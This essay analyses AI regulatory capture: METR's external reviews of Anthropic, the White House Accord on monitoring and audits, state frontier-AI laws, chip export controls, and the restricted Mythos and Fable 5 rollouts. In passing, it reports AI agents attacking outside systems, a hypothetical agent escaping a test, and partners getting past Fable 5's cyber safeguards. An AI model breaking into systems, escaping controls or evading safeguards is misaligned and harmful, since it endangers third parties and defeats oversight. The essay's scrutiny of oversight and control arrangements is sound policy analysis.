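Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules to serve the industry they regulate, and cultural capture is one form of it. For their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over what officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, nine the management of information, and seven a form of cultural capture in which officials defer to people of high status.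 The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some policy goals over others. The interviews can identify routes of influence but cannot show how often companies succeed. The experts' worries also apply more to companies that want to avoid rules than to companies that want rules to keep rivals out.

### Who can study the models

Nobody can lawfully test an AI company's unreleased model or read its internal records without the company's permission, whereas a scientist can measure the air outside a factory without asking the owner. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that they use internally, in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

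In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

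Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic let this criticism through, which counts against the view that dependence silences reviewers. However, the reviewers also saw examples that the company had left out of the public version of its report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

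The public could read all of METR's earlier, shallower review. METR got much deeper access for its next project, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions.

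According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld confidential details so that they would not help other developers move faster. A company would hide that information whether it feared a reckless race or its competitors. The redactions matter because the two organisations disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders have to judge whether they had, without seeing much of the evidence.

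METR's independence is also in dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

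The October review is some evidence that these ties have not made METR lenient. But it does not address Gyges's other objection, that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, keeps its authority over Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

Experts inside a company depend on it even more, and it can overrule them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns from people inside the company months before its models first attacked outsiders.

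Dependence has the best evidence of the four mechanisms, because METR has put the terms of its access in writing. Dependence gives companies real authority over what counts as proof, as a definition of risk should under premise 3. An obvious remedy would be a law giving outside examiners a right of access and a right to publish.

### How a company's terms become public terms

Cultural capture can occur without bribes or threats. James Kwak, a legal scholar who studied it in American finance after the 2008 crisis, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official who spends years talking to company researchers may come to use their vocabulary simply because well-informed people seem to talk that way.

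In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied the vocabulary that AI companies use. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and by July 2025 had assembled 75 documents from the top 25 results for each company. Most were blog posts about policy and opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed a set of labels by reading samples separately and comparing their results, and one of them then labelled all the documents. The team used critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and omissions support somebody's authority.

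De and colleagues found that the companies describe responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely explain who will answer for a particular harm. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, for example, the companies' documents contain plenty about how the company tests its models, how users should check the answers and how governments can help, but little about who compensates the patient. The companies also say that safety work must continue after release because some problems appear only in use. De and colleagues think this gives the companies leeway when something goes wrong.

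The companies did ask for regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing liability law. Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation were also common, which is a little odd because governments regulate both heavily.

De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, that they saw only public documents, and that their results do not generalise. Another weakness is that almost any company statement could confirm their thesis. Google wrote that leaving some especially contentious decisions to companies "would be undemocratic". They interpret this as reinforcing Google's authority over everything else by treating those decisions as exceptions. That may be right, but if Google had claimed every decision for itself, that would also have supported their thesis. The study also examines only the companies'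 websites, so it misses the regulators' offices where capture happens.

Companies invented the safety framework for themselves, and its path into law is easier to follow. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would add if it found them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

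METR had helped to develop the idea, so it did not come only from a company. The law also made a voluntary promise enforceable, which would be a strange result of regulatory capture. But the company still writes the promise. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected to this in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. According to Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models used only internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

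Officials do not always accept a company's account, and the company itself may later back away from it. Calvin's list also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and showed no sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Cultural capture is a plausible explanation of why American law requires frameworks from companies rather than, say, a licence or proof that a product is safe. But nobody has yet shown that lawmakers preferred frameworks because of the companies' influence. They may have chosen frameworks because these already existed and a stricter bill, SB 1047, had just failed.

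### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the companies have adopted at least one term from the government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the December announcements.

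The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
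4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If an agent escapes from a test, the controls should catch it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should notice anything the team missed, and the board should make sure the problem is fixed. The company chooses and pays everyone involved. Their reports go to its own board, and the accord creates no legal duty to tell the public or an injured third party.

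Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the safety failures. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text mentions that laws or regulations might follow, in which case they would start from standards the six companies had set.

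The accord contained no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording for the last step, in which companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

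The auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. An auditor could use that time to help write the standards, but it would then be partly checking its own work.

A harder problem is that nobody has agreed how to do such an audit. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published rules, whereas AI auditors have to decide what to measure, guided by standards that the companies will set under the accord. Few organisations have relevant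 experience, and METR has already worked with four of the six signatories, so some of the auditors may well come from the network described in premise 1.

Another part of the federal arrangements is also secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. They objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. Here the gains described in premise 3 go to both the companies and federal officials, because only they know the terms.

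### What the states require

Three states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires published frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protections for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

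These duties differ from the accord in ways that matter to a critic, because incident reports go outside the company, whistleblowers can bypass the board, and a state can punish a company that breaks its commitments. Still, the punishment is mild, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the New York law covers and far less for the six that signed the accord. The Illinois auditors will also face Cotra's problem unless somebody solves it by 2028.

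Premise 4 compares the result with the likely alternative, and the verdict on the accord depends heavily on which alternative is used. The accord adds some checks compared with having no accord, because the state laws continue to apply, but it leaves the leading companies much freer than a federal law imposing the states' duties everywhere would. Which alternative was more likely is a political judgement, but a president who had already resisted new safety rules was not going to propose such a law.

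The comparison would change if Congress replaced the state laws. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of those laws. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, the proposal it was based on, and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin feared that the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. If such a bill passed, a company known for its safety work would have helped to weaken binding safety rules, which would be a strong example of premise 4.

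### Do safety rules keep rivals out?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the developers of advanced models. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) regard such requests as a way for powerful companies to strengthen their position. They compare these companies with the railway tycoons, who found that laws they had helped to write could protect them from newcomers.

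A more recent example comes from 2009, when Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that gave federal officials power over tobacco. Its smaller competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. Their objection had merit, but cigarettes kill people and many health campaigners wanted the same law, so the advantage to Philip Morris does not settle whether the law was good.

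Compliance costs can favour large AI companies too. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million a year and 0.01% at one with $50 billion. But the New York law does not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million, so a small newcomer would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest for medium-sized companies just above that threshold. No federal licence of the kind Altman proposed exists, and the accord binds nobody outside the six. The state laws are also too new for anyone to have counted the competitors they deterred.

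The companies' lobbying is further evidence against this mechanism. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though they should have supported it if safety laws protected the leading companies. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that set out to defeat the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047, then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei says the company also argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

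A company can oppose a strict state law and still prefer a weak federal law to none, particularly if the federal law overrides state laws. Lobbying against a bill therefore doesn't prove that the bill would have hurt the company relative to its rivals. But this lobbying does make it hard to believe that safety advocates and AI companies have been pursuing a common plan. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that most of the big companies fought, ARI asked for disclosure, and other groups want to slow development. For now, the claim that safety rules shut out competitors is a reasonable prediction about licensing, but the rules that exist offer little support for it.

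### Does safety work make it acceptable to continue?

Vertesi and her co-authors make a much broader claim than the one about licences. They use "the Project of AI" to mean the effort by investors and companies to amass money, chips, data centres and political connections, and they think much criticism of AI helps this effort. Their paper builds on existing work in communication, economic sociology and STS, and has no new data. They describe five "decoys", subjects that seem to offer a way to hold companies to account but draw attention away from how those companies accumulate power. These are what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, how it will disrupt work, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

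In the safety decoy, people worry about a system's technical details or about human extinction, and companies present themselves as the best placed to prevent the harm. The companies then receive money and trust to build more systems, while nobody asks whether a few companies should have so much power.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stated part of this reasoning openly. In a document that De and colleagues quote, OpenAI argued that to deal with the effects of AGI on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei calls Anthropic's version the "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. He told Calvin that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. The argument rests on the assumption that somebody will build advanced AI in any case, so a careful company should be among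 the leaders and must keep building to stay there. A new danger then gives the careful company a reason to go faster, or at least no slower than its rivals.

The reasoning could be correct. If a careless company would otherwise set the pace, a careful one in the lead might prevent a great deal of harm. But the reasoning depends mostly on the assumption that others will build the technology anyway, and a company that spends heavily on computing power helps to make that assumption true. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Vertesi and colleagues are most persuasive on this point, because talk of inevitability does turn a choice into a necessity.

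Their larger thesis is harder to assess. They allow that some decoys arose without anyone planning them and that well-meaning critics sustain them, so nothing about a critic's intentions could count against the thesis. They list biased algorithms and suicides encouraged by chatbots among the subjects that can absorb critics' attention, although they consider both harms reprehensible. If they are right, the charge applies as much to the field's opponents as to AI safety in the narrow sense, and it cannot show that research on existential risk favours companies more than research on discrimination does. They also treat the technology's abilities as minor compared with the money around it, which was defensible when they wrote, but since July 2026 regulators have had to worry about both.

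Their remedies include stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, which someone could support without accepting the theory of decoys. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether committees that took up AI safety held fewer hearings on mergers and market power than similar committees that did not.

The accord is the closest thing to a direct test of whether safety work gets companies permission to continue. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, greeted it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Officials could cite the companies' promises to justify not regulating them, but the promises probably did not change the decision, because Trump opposed new rules before the companies promised anything. The case therefore leaves open whether anyone would have stopped the companies without those promises.

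AI firms can also have legal reasons, unrelated to prestige, to warn about their technology. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, prepared for a sale of shares, included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law exposes a company to lawsuits if it hides serious risks from investors, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to include the warning whether or not anyone hoped it would raise the share price. Some critics would instead see it as a boast about the power of the product.

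### Motives and costs

Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that he said had been good for safety but bad for Anthropic's business, including strict filters on biological questions, support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and a delay to the release of its Mythos model. He conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, did not think any of the decisions was a scheme, though he suspected that other considerations had forced some of them.

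A costly decision is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose something cheaper. But it isn't proof, since a company that expects to need governments' trust for decades may willingly lose some customers now. Its leaders may not know how much they acted on principle and how much for business reasons, and outside researchers are even less likely to find out. Both the accusation that safety talk is a cover for profit and the denial depend on motives that nobody can observe.

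It is much easier to observe whether a company will accept a check that it cannot cancel. Anthropic deserves credit for not vetoing METR's review in October, but it had the power to do so. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. If those terms let evaluators publish damaging evidence over a company's objection, the company would lose some of its power to define risk, whatever its reasons for agreeing.

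## Restricting access to chips and models

Safety arguments can also determine who gets to use a technology. A government may block exports of a chip, and a company may let 50 organisations use a model and refuse everyone else. Those who get access gain an advantage from a restriction that was justified, at least officially, by someone's account of a danger. These restrictions are a good test of premises 3 and 4 because they usually leave a record of who received what and who decided.

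### The nuclear bargain

The usual precedent for such restrictions is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its many other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they don't divert material from power stations to bombs. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member, including the five, undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In practice the promises are unequal, since inspectors can visit a uranium plant in Brazil but nobody can make the five disarm.

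India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty relied on these weapons for their own security while telling other countries to do without them, and that members had made this division permanent in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. He saw no reason why the weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the great powers safer.

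"Apartheid" describes one feature of the treaty fairly well. The treaty recognises a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a nuclear device before 1967, and good behaviour cannot earn any other state that status. But a government can object to a double standard either by asking the five recognised powers to disarm or by arming itself. India's tests, which Pakistan answered within weeks, made South Asia more dangerous. The division also proved less rigid than Singh had suggested. In 2008, under US pressure, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from a rule that still applied to other countries outside the treaty. This allowed a large country with a powerful ally to get civilian technology without signing the treaty or disarming.

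*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them which approaches failed, and makes drastic proposals easier to discuss because serious people once proposed something similar. Her selection may favour this conclusion, since she excluded works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and outright sceptics might well have written some of those.

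AI still differs greatly from nuclear weapons. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and radioactive, while anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Several works Hatz reviewed also point out that nothing has yet produced agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. For a critic concerned with hierarchy, the most important difference is that AI has uses throughout the economy. A country without a bomb can still have good banks and hospitals, but a country without advanced AI may fall behind in both. Withholding AI therefore harms the excluded country more than withholding the bomb does, so a fair bargain would have to offer it more in return.

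Such a bargain may be hard to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities. In one of the studies Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. On this account, the unequal rule was adopted once it suited the two most powerful states, much as critics of AI safety would expect.

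Some proposals for AI do include a bargain. Under "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold advanced chips and similar inputs from states that stayed out. Hatz warns that relying on a "club" of advanced states could still widen the gap between countries. So far, American policy has done much more to withhold these inputs than to share the benefits of AI.

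### Counting operations and controlling chips

For years, models trained with more arithmetic operations tended to be more capable, so regulators began to use the number of operations as a sign of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) observes that the order was justified by a model's possible effects, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its threshold was based on an input to training. Officials can measure operations far more easily than a user's intentions.

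Chip export controls determine who can buy the hardware to build models, whereas a compute threshold only determines which models bring legal duties. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain limits on processing power and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The stated purpose was to slow China's military modernisation.

In January 2025 the department extended this approach to most of the world with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America, would get advanced chips easily. Countries such as China would get none, and the rest, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would have quotas. The framework resembled a Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips, but one government wrote it and the countries in the lower tiers had not agreed to it. In May, two days before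 the main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. That December it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue.

Restrictions on chip sales left a gap, because a company in Shanghai can rent time on Nvidia chips in another country's data centre. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the American response in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Since 19 November, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The American government can therefore block a transaction between two foreign companies outside the United States. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026)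 cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this remote access entirely.

These controls plainly help the country that is already ahead, but it is much less clear that safety expertise produced them. The October 2022 rules came seven months before the extinction statement, and officials justified them by military rivalry. AI safety researchers later gave the policy another justification, arguing for governing AI through its hardware because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. To use chip controls as evidence for premise 4, a critic would have to show that this justification kept the controls in place or made them stricter than rivalry alone would have.

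### Scarcity presented as security

Gupta and Reddie think the whole approach rests on a mistake, the "LLM mirage", which is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting this power is enough to prevent misuse. They point out that Chinese companies trained the strong models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip. Such models can help destroy a tank, and no compute threshold would cover them.

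They also argue that a rule built on a poor measure is easy to bargain away. The government never defined the "weaponisation" it wanted to prevent, so it could rescind the diffusion framework by citing burdens on industry and diplomacy, without showing that the danger had passed. The H200 sales illustrate this, because if the chip was too dangerous to sell, giving the Treasury part of the price did not make it safer.

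A related criticism is that these restrictions keep some countries technologically underdeveloped. Tiers and thresholds sort countries by their alliances and their place in the supply chain, with little regard for evidence that they would misuse AI. Countries without good access cannot build their own systems, so they have to rent American ones. Foreign companies also sell them surveillance tools that need little computing power and that the rules do not cover. Gupta and Reddie call this approach "security-through-scarcity" and say that in the Global South it amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". They describe the process as securitisation led by institutions in rich countries.

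Parts of this critique are persuasive. A government that treats a foreign laboratory as a security problem because of its location, without evidence about what it does, is applying the kind of status rule that Singh complained about. But a threshold of 10^26 operations is a weak example of a barrier, because no start-up in Nairobi trains anything near that size, and a rule that exempts small models should favour start-ups there over their American competitors. Chip quotas are a better example, but the 2025 quotas never took effect, and Gupta and Reddie do not show what any particular country lost under the controls. Even without export rules, price and electricity would keep many universities in poor countries from running thousands of H200s.

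They propose testing directly whether a system can do dangerous things, and adjusting the thresholds when tests show that weaker hardware is enough. This would improve the measure, but the tests would take place at American government bodies, so the United States would still decide what counts as dangerous for everyone else. Gupta and Reddie partly acknowledge the problem, warning that such an arrangement could legitimise a narrow, state-centred idea of security.

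Their doubts about compute gained support in December 2026 from a company that the thresholds cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Ho and colleagues had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have needed fewer than 5 × 10^23 three years later.

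A fixed threshold therefore becomes less informative every year. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall outside the definition, although a developer that has trained one larger model still has duties under the law. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25, which covers models trained with a tenth as much compute, but the same problem will arise there later. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless systems along with the dangerous ones.

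Chip controls can still be useful despite Kaplan's figures. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A country short of chips will make slower progress even if each finished model is cheap to train, as Moonshot apparently expects. Controlling chips can therefore still hold back a competitor, but compute has become a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, which makes the controls harder to defend purely on grounds of safety.

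### Fifty partners and everyone else

Companies can also restrict access to a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but would let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software before other developers had comparable models. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

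The announcement listed eleven outside partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Some 40 other organisations that maintain critical software brought the group to about 50. Anthropic gave a political reason alongside the technical one, writing that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Anthropic called Mythos a general-purpose model whose cybersecurity abilities came from its skill at programming and reasoning, though much of the press described it as a tool designed to find flaws in code. The difference matters for hierarchy because an organisation that receives a general-purpose model for defence also gains better programming ability than its competitors can hire, whatever the conditions of use. Anthropic's description also counts against Gupta and Reddie's view that the AI systems most important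 to security are small and specialised.

Some outsiders thought the restriction was justified. The independent developer Simon Willison titled his post that day *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Governments and banks that had been left out mostly accepted that the model was dangerous, but they objected to being exposed to that danger without being able to use the model to defend themselves.

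According to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was in the first group given access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that three large financial technology companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked to test their own systems with it. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said the country faced "a new threat which is as big as a threat of war", according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. The government negotiated with both Washington and Anthropic.

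Indian officials also wanted Anthropic's models hosted in India, arguing that banks and telecommunications companies should not depend on AI that runs on foreign infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reports that India at one point refused to let its banks use Mythos at all. A government can reasonably fear both lacking access to a foreign system and depending on one.

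European officials worried about competition as well as attacks. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reports that large American banks had received Mythos first and that Anthropic planned to include European banks within days or weeks. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, as saying that all relevant institutions should have the model "to avoid competitive distortions". A week later, the German central bank's chief supervisor urged the European Union to seek access. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access, because Mythos had found flaws in systems that Europeans used every day and no European institution could see the findings.

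Britain was in a better position because its AI Security Institute was allowed to test Mythos early, as Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes. The institute had an established relationship with the company and staff who knew how to test such a model. The government's expertise in AI safety earned Britain access that its larger neighbours lacked.

By late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. An official cited security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The government had no published rule on the subject, but an excluded organisation's chances of gaining access now depended on the White House's view as well as Anthropic's.

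The European Union had some leverage too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that after Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice, a Commission spokesman said the EU would use its new enforcement powers from August to secure access if necessary. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission a model of its own. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), though the terms of secure access were not yet settled.

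The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, chosen after weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

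That is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with a limited number of places. It also predictably favours a company whose software runs everywhere over the national bank of a country with five million people. Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 had access, at most 0.1% of that number.

### The directive of 12 June

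On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave a limited group access to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and other areas, to the general public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version.

The order used export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It therefore covered a Canadian engineer in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as a bank in Mumbai. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

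The two sides agree that the dispute began when Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, reported that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic responded.

According to the government, the warning came from a trusted partner and Anthropic dismissed it. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The outlet reported that five other companies had also found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyberattack abilities. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. IAPP reports that a White House official told Politico the government had turned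 to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours.

Anthropic's account agrees that the order was given but differs on nearly every other point. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. According to the statement, the company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No tester had found a general way around the safeguards, the company said, and it thought perfect protection was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt all new frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company received 90 minutes'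 notice to take the models down.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government did not publish its evidence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another concern, that a group linked to China might have obtained the model. But Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence officials had for this, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

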